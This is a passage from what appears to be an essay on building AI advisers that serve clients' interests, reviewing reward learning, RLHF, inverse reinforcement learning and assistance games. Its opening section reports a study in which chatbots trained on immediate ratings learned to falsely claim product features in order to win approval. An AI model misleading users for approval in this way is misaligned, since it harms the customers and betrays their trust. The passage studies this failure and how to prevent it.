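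### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Most people who rate a piece of advice have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences first. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation that has left the user in a state of mind z. In both, U(s, z) is the value the user can expect if the true state of the world is s:

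foresight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from a separate simulation of the world

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A chatbot that falsely says one model has 8K changes the customer's beliefs, which raises both the foresight value and the rating. In the simulation, the customer buys the television and discovers that it lacks 8K, so the rating falls. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot gain by making the customer more optimistic.

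Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. In the shopping task, the user's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. A large language model simulated the raters during training and supplied 10,000 comparisons per task.

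When these raters judged the conversation straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products did not have. When the raters saw a simulated outcome before judging, both satisfaction and utility rose.

The researchers trained some chatbots with a reward model and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Hindsight helped in both cases, so the problem of judging too early and its remedy both lay in the data and applied to both training methods.

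They then tested two of the DPO chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
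| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the other chatbot, which was trained on hindsight. This is direct evidence that approval can track benefit reasonably well when the adviser does not tend to mislead people. The difference between the chatbots also means that a designer who finds users' ratings accurate before training cannot assume they will stay accurate once the system has learned to raise them.

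The shopping task was easier than a fiduciary's work usually is. The researchers told participants what they needed, so their real interests were known, and the outcome was clear a minute later. A pension adviser would have to simulate decades of outcomes. A sensible investment can also lose money through bad luck, and a rater who saw only that outcome would punish good advice. Averaging over many simulated futures would correct for luck, but the ratings would then depend on how well the simulation represents the market, including its rare disasters.

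Hindsight also helps only people who recognise that an outcome was bad. It would probably identify the messages that Claude's users regretted sending, but it would do less for the users who still believed what the chatbot had told them, unless someone showed them evidence that it was false.

### Filtering out careless ratings

Designers can also improve feedback by choosing whose ratings to use. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, deal with users who click on one of two answers without reading them. They take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a particular user does so with probability

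1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. With μ = 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70 per cent of the time and a random clicker 50 per cent. The designer estimates η from each user's record and discards ratings from the least attentive. In Cai and Li's experiments, training on the remaining ratings gave better models.

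This removes random errors, but not the systematic ones that lead to sycophancy. A user who reads both answers carefully and prefers the flattering one can count as fully attentive. If most people like flattery and the stronger model flatters more, the method could even mistake users who prefer the less flattering answer for careless ones.

### Where people most need a fiduciary

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is widest where people need a fiduciary. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot could mislead customers because it had information about the products that they could not check, and people depend on doctors and investment advisers for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was generally more common when people showed signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. However, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people of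 all kinds, and that controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by protecting a vulnerable minority and trusting everyone else's ratings.

The type of question seems to matter more. Clients can judge whether an explanation was clear or a payment arrived on time, so their approval is probably good training data for those questions. Their approval is much less reliable on whether a fund suits them or a symptom is harmless, because they find out late or never, and because one answer is more pleasant to hear.

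For advice of this second type, premise 3 is well supported for raw behaviour and immediate approval. But the premise is about data, and some of the clearest failures involved rewards. OpenAI's update added users' ratings to a reward signal, and some of the misleading shopping chatbots had learned from a reward model. Fitting a reward function to immediate ratings does not remove their bias. The shopping chatbots improved because the raters saw what happened to the customer, whether or not a reward model was used.

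## Learning a reward function, and what it makes possible

Premise 4 is that a separately learned reward function can represent a principal's interests better than a directly trained policy. A reward function fitted to biased ratings keeps their bias, so the premise needs other support. Most of that support comes from what a designer can do with a reward function after learning it.

### Rewards from behaviour

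Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. Suppose a client gets a reward of K for each year she keeps her savings, and would get a single reward of S if she spent them. If she always keeps them and her discount factor is 0.95, a designer who assumes she chooses well can conclude that 20K is at least S. Many values of K and S meet this condition, including zero for both.

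People don't always choose the best option, so many methods replace the strict condition with a probability. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on a version in which a person is more likely to follow a trajectory the higher its total reward. If chance plays no part in the environment, the probability is proportional to the exponential of that total. The designer then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Behavioural cloning also makes these trajectories as probable as possible, but it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, whereas here the designer can adjust them only by changing the rewards for outcomes or actions.

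### Rewards from comparisons

Many people can say which of two results they prefer even if they could not produce either. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into rewards. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

The preference depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, the person prefers A half the time. If A is worth one point more, they prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is worth three points more, 95 per cent. A designer can also infer the difference in reward from people's choices. If clients prefer a steady portfolio to a volatile one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the steady one is worth about one point more.

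The reward model is usually a neural network that scores each trajectory. Training adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The designer then trains a policy to maximise the model's scores. These two stages make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For language models, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual sequence, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) summarises as demonstrations, rankings, reward modelling and policy optimisation. Because the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, the system can train on far more cases than people could label.

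### One reward function, several kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices that a person makes from a set of options. Their formula gives the probability that the person chooses option c from the set C if the reward function is r:

P(c | r, C) = exp( k E[r(ψ(c))] ) / Σ exp( k E[r(ψ(c′))] )

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The *grounding function* ψ maps an option to the system behaviour it stands for, and E is again the expected value. k measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high k they almost always pick it. With two options and k = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

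| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have followed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every adjustment the person could have made | The system's trajectory, altered to fit the adjustment |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping at that moment, or carrying on as planned |

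Suppose an investment system is about to buy a volatile fund when the client presses "stop". Before the press, the designer considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, the client dislikes volatility and the purchase is worth −2 to her. Under the other, she doesn't mind volatility and the purchase is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 under both. With k = 1, she would press the button with probability 0.88 if she disliked volatility and 0.27 if she didn't. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the probability that she dislikes volatility from 50 to 77 per cent. Her answer to a question can update the same estimate. If the system later asks her to choose between the fund and holding cash, also worth 0, and she chooses cash, the probability rises to 91 per cent.

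This gives some support to premise 4, because a designer who can describe how health records or a trustee's judgement relate to the client's interests can add them to the same reward function. But the designer has to guess which options the client had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. If a client's employer offered only one pension fund, the fact that she holds it is no evidence that she likes it. A designer who assumed she had chosen it from the whole market would infer a strong preference.

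Combining evidence also doesn't always help in practice. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten simulated environments. Several kinds worked at least as well as comparisons. When the researchers averaged all six reward models, the result matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task but did no better than the average single kind in a walking task.

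### Adapting to new circumstances

A separate reward function is most clearly useful when the world changes but the client's aims don't. Suppose a client can hold Fund A, which returns 6 per cent a year before fees, or Fund B, which returns 5.5 per cent. Both charge 0.2 per cent. She always holds A, which nets her 5.8 per cent instead of 5.3. One system clones her behaviour and another learns a reward function based on net return, and both hold A.

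Fund A then raises its fee to 1.2 per cent, so its net return falls to 4.8 per cent while B's stays at 5.3. The clone keeps A, because the client held A in every record. The other system recomputes its policy and switches to B. On $100,000 over twenty years, staying with A would cost her about $25,500.

The second system does better only because its reward function is based on net return. The client's record fits equally well with a reward for return before fees or a reward for holding Fund A for its own sake, and a system using either would keep A. The designer has to know, or find out, that the client cares about return after fees.

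Fu and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Under certain conditions on the environment, a learned reward function must depend only on states to stay correct under every change in how the environment works. A reward attached to actions can simply encourage the system to mimic the expert. In the fund example, the client's wealth after fees is part of the state, while buying Fund A is an action. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a method that learned rewards on states did about as well as a leading imitation method when the environment stayed the same, and much better when it changed.

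*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes learning a reward function from a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards. The researchers then disabled the robot's front two legs. A copy of the original gait would have been of little use, because the robot now needed a different one, but retraining it with the same reward function brought it close to the expert's score in all five trials.

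However, a reward that depends only on states doesn't suit every client. A client who objects to short selling, for example, cares about an action as well as her final wealth. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the restriction to states strict and propose a method that relaxes it.

A copied policy can also adapt if it has the right information. *ADAIL* (Lu and Tompson, 2020) gave an imitation policy an estimate of how its environment currently worked, and the policy outperformed several other methods in simulated tasks where the environment's workings varied. Similarly, a clone that saw only each fund's net return, without its name, could learn to pick the higher number and would switch to B. Part of the reward-based system's advantage therefore comes from the designer's knowledge of what matters. But some changes,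 like the one to the robot's legs, require a new plan rather than a new input to an old rule, and the designer then needs a goal to plan towards.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A client who hires an adviser usually wants better results than she gets alone, but inverse reinforcement learning does not automatically provide them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that the method usually looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. If the demonstrator performs badly, a system that maximises that function will tend to perform badly too.

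Their algorithm, T-REX, needs several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to find rewards that explain the ranking, so the rewards favour whatever the better demonstrations have more of. A policy optimised for these rewards can then produce more of it than any of the demonstrations did.

The researchers tested this on eight Atari video games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations from an AI player at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX was given the screen images with the score hidden. It learned a reward function from the ranking, then trained on that reward for 50 million frames. Its average score beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table compares T-REX on five of these games with a form of behavioural cloning that learns from observations alone.

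| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

Cloning scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games when the researchers replaced the true rankings with the judgements of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were right in 63 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the game. When it was trained on recordings of human beginners instead of the AI player, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

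These results show that a system can learn a goal from poor attempts and then pursue it much better, but not that learning a reward function beats training directly on the same data, because cloning didn't use the rankings. The failure in Hero also matters for a fiduciary. The researchers attribute it to the game's complexity and to a reward function that extrapolated poorly beyond the demonstrations.

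A client could give a similar system a ranking of her past ten years, from worst to best. If she paid lower fees and held more shares in the good years, the system might learn to reward both. Cutting her fees further would probably help her, but putting everything into shares might ruin her. The ranking also has to reflect her interests, because if she ranks the years by how exciting they were, the system will learn to reward excitement.

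Later researchers have tried to do without a supplied ranking. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes D-REX, a follow-up by Brown and others that generates the ranking automatically. The method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for exploring, but it can surpass the expert only in tasks where seeking novelty helps, and it rarely helps in managing a trust. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the designer instead states how far from optimal the demonstrator might be.

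In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn from many demonstrators whose skill is unknown. They assume that each one acts well some fraction of the time and that all share the same good and bad habits. They train a neural network to predict who produced each action, then use the differences between demonstrators to estimate which actions belong with the good habits, and use these estimates as rewards. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training on only the good actions, even when every demonstrator acted well just 5 to 15 per cent of the time. An expert still has to label at least one action, because the data are enough to separate the two kinds of behaviour but not to identify the good one.

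All these methods add something that the recorded behaviour doesn't contain, whether a ranking, an expert's label or an assumption about the task. For a fiduciary system, the addition has to be information about the principal's interests.

### Patience, legal limits and inspection

With a separate reward function, a designer can also advise a client as if the client were more patient, as Benthall and Shekman suggest. But the advice depends on how patient the designer assumed the client was when learning the rewards.

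Suppose a client spends her pot, which is worth 10 to her at once. If the designer assumes a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the pot for ever would be worth 5K, where K is the yearly value of the income from it, so her choice shows only that K is at most 2. K could be 1. If the system used that value with a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the pot would be worth 20, and the system would advise her to keep it. But if the designer had assumed 0.95 when learning K, her choice would have shown that K is at most 0.5, so keeping the pot would be worth no more than spending it. The same record can therefore lead to opposite advice, depending on whether the designer attributes her spending to impatience or to a low value of the income. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that designers must assume or estimate the discount factor. They add that real people don't discount at a constant rate, because they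 mind a delay much more when it is close.

Legal limits are easier to add to a system with a reward function than to a cloned policy. Benthall and Shekman suggest translating a legal rule into a formal specification where possible, or making it part of the objective or a constraint on it. Suppose a trust's terms forbid any fund that charges more than 1 per cent. A system with a reward function can exclude those funds and choose the best of the rest. A designer can also block forbidden actions in a cloned policy, but if the client always held Fund A and the rule excludes it, her record doesn't show what she would choose instead. If clients did choose other funds, the clone would pick the next most common choice, which may not be the next best.

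An auditor can also examine a separate reward function. Benthall and Shekman list "transparent objective functions" among the duties that others have proposed for AI assistants. In the fund example, an auditor could see that the system maximises net return and ask the client whether that is what she wants. Inspection can reveal faults even when the reward function is a neural network. Brown and colleagues compared their learned rewards with true scores and found that the reward function for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. The policy still beat the best demonstration, so its score alone would not have exposed the problem.

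However, an auditor cannot rely on the reward function alone and must also test how the system behaves. Metz and colleagues found that the correlation between a learned reward function and the true one was a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performed. In one environment, the policy was mediocre despite a high correlation, while in another it did nearly as well as an expert despite a low one.

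### Staying uncertain about the reward

A system trained by RLHF normally treats its learned reward function as correct. In an assistance game, the system treats the reward function as something it still has to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, defines the game for two players, "a human or principal" and a robot. Both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, on each player's action and on θ, the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it as the human acts. The players try to maximise

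E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where β is the discount factor and t counts the steps. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this also removes the incentive to deceive, since the robot's reward depends on the human's real goal instead of on their approval.

Uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask. Suppose a client's savings account has stopped paying interest. The system thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would like the money in a fixed-term account, which would be worth 10 to her. Otherwise she needs the money at hand, and moving it would be worth −10. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Moving it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the system asks first, it takes up time that she values at 1 but moves the money only if she agrees, so the expected value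 is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The system should therefore ask, unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that she would like the money moved.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. The assistant writes down several guesses about what the user wants, judges how well each fits the conversation and simulates the answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. An assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Another language model simulated the users, so the test doesn't show how well the method understands real people.

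Most assistance games are too hard to solve exactly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. Over many rounds, the human and assistant can approach 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the value of the best joint strategy. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

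### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a much larger problem than earlier studies, which had fewer than 20 possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant cannot see which. The assistant watches and can also place or break blocks. The pair gains one point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change.

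A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. During training, the system uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

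Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models. Models that only maximised the reward built too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. Models cloned from the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because of compounding errors. After ten minutes, the best clone had built 41 per cent of a house, compared with 80 per cent for real people. The researchers chose piKL, which had built 75 per cent by then. piKL combines a cloned policy with planning, so this reward-based system still relied on behavioural cloning to represent the person it was helping.

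The researchers compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation. That assistant first learned to predict the moves of a simulated builder, and then to copy a human expert who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. With the simulated human as the builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Human actions per house | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
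| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house once alone, once with each of the two AI assistants and once with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others itself.

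This is good evidence that a system can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and do more than repeat that behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for reward learning as a whole. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with a full RLHF system, partly because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that scored every block against the true plan. The task also required learning only which house the person was building, not what makes a house good.

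Most importantly for a fiduciary, the builders could see the plan on their screens and were never mistaken about the goal. Assistance games generally make the same assumption, since the human knows θ. Benthall and Shekman call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning promising because an expert deliberately teaches the system. But a client who needs a fiduciary may not be an expert on her own interests. If the gambler cancels a delay on his withdrawal on a Friday night, a standard assistance game treats this as evidence of what he wants. A designer could give the cancellation less weight by assuming a lower k on Friday nights, but would need other evidence that his judgement is worse then.

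*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train an assistant to help people reach situations where they have many choices, without inferring their goals. For example, the assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. A fiduciary system could use a similar objective to keep a client's options open while it is unsure of her interests, but it would still need some account of those interests when she asks which option to take.

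## How a learned reward function goes wrong

Replanning in a new market and improving on a client's own choices both require a reward function that is roughly right. Premise 4 fails if the data cannot identify such a function, or if optimising a slightly wrong one serves the client worse than a directly trained policy would.

### Many rewards behind one policy

In 2000, Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. These always include the function that scores every action 0, because every policy is optimal under it. They suggested choosing a function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the all-zero function, but the client's real reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

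Some of the wrong functions look quite sensible. A designer can assign any number h(s) to each state and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E( h(s′) | s, a ) − h(s)

The h added in one year cancels the h subtracted in the next, leaving only the h for the starting state. No policy can change that value, so the best policy stays the same.

The client with the pot of savings gets 1 for each year she keeps it or 10 for spending it, and her discount factor is 0.95. If h is 20 for a full pot and 0 for an empty one, the altered reward is 1 + 0.95 × 20 − 20 = 0 for keeping the pot and 10 − 20 = −10 for spending it. Keeping the pot for ever is best under both the real and the altered rewards, so a system cannot tell from her record in this market which are right. Then the market becomes riskier, and each year the pot has a one in ten chance of being empty by the next. Under her real rewards,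 keeping is now worth about 6.9 and spending is still worth 10, so she should spend. A system with the altered rewards still compares 0 with −10 and keeps the pot.

The example undermines the main practical reason for learning a reward function, which is that the system can adapt when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about economics and machine learning in general. By their count, a policy for a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 20 free numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it have 321.

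Extra information can narrow the choice. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if a person's choices include a particular kind of randomness, an observer can recover that person's rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Few clients provide such a record. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in new conditions.

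If the designer leaves out a fact that affects people's behaviour, the learned reward can also count its effect as a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) gives the example of people who appear to like staying at home but may be looking after children. An assistant that acted on the apparent preference would stop suggesting outings instead of helping them find a babysitter.

Even so, inverse reinforcement learning can be useful without identifying everything. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Its designers could compare a huge number of people making similar choices on different roads, whereas a pension adviser sees each client make only a few large decisions, often just once each.

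### Separating goals from mistakes

Most of these results assume that the person chooses well, apart from random slips. A fiduciary's clients often don't, so the designer has to work out both what a client wants and how the client goes wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

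In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p is whatever turns R into a policy, including all the person's biases. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, π, perfectly, so watching for longer would not help.

Their argument starts from the fact that every reward function R fits the person's policy π, because some planner produces π from R. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π. Without an assumption about planners, the observer therefore cannot rule out any R. Whatever the observer does for the person, there is some R under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

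When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule, known as Occam's razor, by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits has to generate π, so none can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
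- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each action in π earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these pairs needs only π and a few more lines of code. In the second pair, the reward function adds nothing, because a system that maximises it copies the person's behaviour.

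Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation of behaviour from its opposite. If the sign of the reward function in a reasonable planner-reward pair is reversed, and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. By this measure, the explanation that a client wants a comfortable retirement and sometimes makes mistakes is about as simple as the explanation that the client wants to be poor and nearly always fails.

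Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this conjecture, the reversed pair shows that simplicity cannot identify what a person wants, provided that the programming language can express the reversal briefly, as any ordinary language can.

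*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, points out that scientists can tolerate a similar ambiguity, because two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for an adviser, because two accounts of a client can predict the same behaviour but call for opposite help.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another. The law gives a fiduciary some of them, such as the assumption that a trust's beneficiaries would rather not lose their money. The theorem therefore still allows a reward function to be learned, but it shows that no algorithm can infer a client's interests from behaviour alone.

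### £100 now or £130 in a year

Suppose a client takes £100 now over £130 in a year. She may be impatient. With a discount factor of 0.7, the £130 is worth £91 to her today. With a factor of 0.95 it would be worth £123.50, more than £100, so an adviser who thinks she is too impatient should perhaps tell her to wait. Or she may be patient, with a factor of 0.95, but behind on her rent, so that money now is worth one and a half times its face value to her. The £100 is then worth 150 to her and the later £130 is worth 123.50, so she is right to take the £100.

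In general, if money now is worth u times its face value and her discount factor is β, she takes the £100 whenever 100u is more than 130β. Every pair of values that satisfies this condition explains her choice equally well. Valued at a discount factor of 0.95, waiting gains the impatient client £23.50 and costs the client with rent arrears the equivalent of £26.50, so the system should advise waiting only if it is more than 53 per cent sure that the cause is impatience.

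A technical default can determine whether an algorithm attributes a client's choice to impatience or to urgent need, without anyone noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person, whereas engineers often treat it as a setting that makes the calculations work. An engineer who sets it to 0.99 has assumed that the client is patient. The algorithm can then explain her choice only by an urgent need, and will advise her to take the money. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that the data may do little to correct such a setting. In a small test problem with two experts, the researchers found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour for each combination of discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of these functions generalised badly to new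 tasks.

The adviser can learn more by asking the client to choose between £100 in a year and £130 in two years. The table also includes a client with *present bias*, who has a discount factor of 0.95 and multiplies the value of anything in the future by an extra 0.7.

| Client | £100 now or £130 in one year | £100 in one year or £130 in two |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 100 against 91: takes £100 | 70 against 63.70: takes £100 |
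| Urgent need now | 150 against 123.50: takes £100 | 95 against 117.30: waits |
| Present bias | 100 against 86.50: takes £100 | 66.50 against 82.10: waits |

The new question separates steady impatience from a temporary need, but the client with present bias gives the same answers as the client who has rent to pay. Offering the original choice again next year might separate these two clients, since the need may have passed by then, but checking the client's rent account would be quicker.

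Even with all the facts, an adviser has to make judgements about values. For example, an adviser who knows that a client is impatient still has to decide whether the impatience is a mistake. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a data fiduciary may have a duty to be more patient than its principals, though a client of 85 may have good reasons to discount the future heavily.

### Models of bias, and asking

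A designer can respond to Armstrong and Mindermann by building known human failings into the model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites research in which modelling people's systematic irrationality gave better estimates of their rewards than assuming they were perfectly rational. It also warns against discounting all judgements made in situations that tend to cause bias, because some people avoid the bias and their answers are especially informative. For example, an adviser who ignored everything clients said during a market crash would also ignore the few who stayed calm.

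These models contain normative assumptions, but a designer can state and test many of them. Designers often leave unstated the assumption that people don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for learning from imperfect people treat the way those people choose as fixed. A new investor who sells in her first crash and holds on in her second may have learned something. If so, an average of the two decisions matches neither how she chose then nor how she chooses now.

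A designer can also consider several explanations instead of choosing one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates preferences together with the parameters of the decision process, including the discount factor. The method produces a range of possible preferences, each with a probability. The paper's subjects were language models, not people. A wide range is still useful for a fiduciary system, which can use it to decide when to ask the principal.

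In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can learn by acting instead of just watching. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and the observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose a fund has a good year 40 per cent of the time, and a client mistakes half of its bad years for good ones. She then perceives a good year 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). If she misperceives every fund in this way, her choices follow the same pattern as those of a client who perceives results correctly and whose funds really do have good years that often, so an observer can't tell the two clients apart just by watching.

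Confirmation bias is easier to expose. A client with this bias discounts bad news about a fund in proportion to her trust in it, and Biechy and colleagues prove that she may hold a worse fund for ever. If the observer makes a fund she trusts fail many times in a row, she will probably stay with it, while an unbiased client will leave. The observer can calculate in advance how many failures the test needs for any desired accuracy. But the test can miss fixed misperceptions. For example, a client who overlooks some good years but recognises every bad one reacts to a run of failures as an unbiased client would.

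A fiduciary could not cause real losses to see how a client reacts, though it could run a similar test with a practice account. It usually has easier options. The observer in this model cannot see results, but an investment adviser knows how each fund performed and can ask what the client believes. It could start by asking the client who took the £100, "Do you need the money for something this month?" Her answer may be wrong or incomplete, so the adviser would still have to make assumptions, but it would have evidence about why she took the money instead of only a guess.

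### What optimisation does to an incomplete reward

A reward function can be dangerous if it leaves something out, even if everything it includes is correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another.

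If the machine settles on a final state, it drives every attribute its objective omits to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and get a higher score. An investment system that maximises return and ignores ready cash would therefore invest all the client's money.

The gains may outweigh this loss. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, roughly, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if limited resources stop the person from staying well off by trading ever more of one attribute for another, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but has the system optimise only two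 of them. The designer's overall utility, the sum of all four, rises at first but ends up lower than at the start, whichever two the designer picks.

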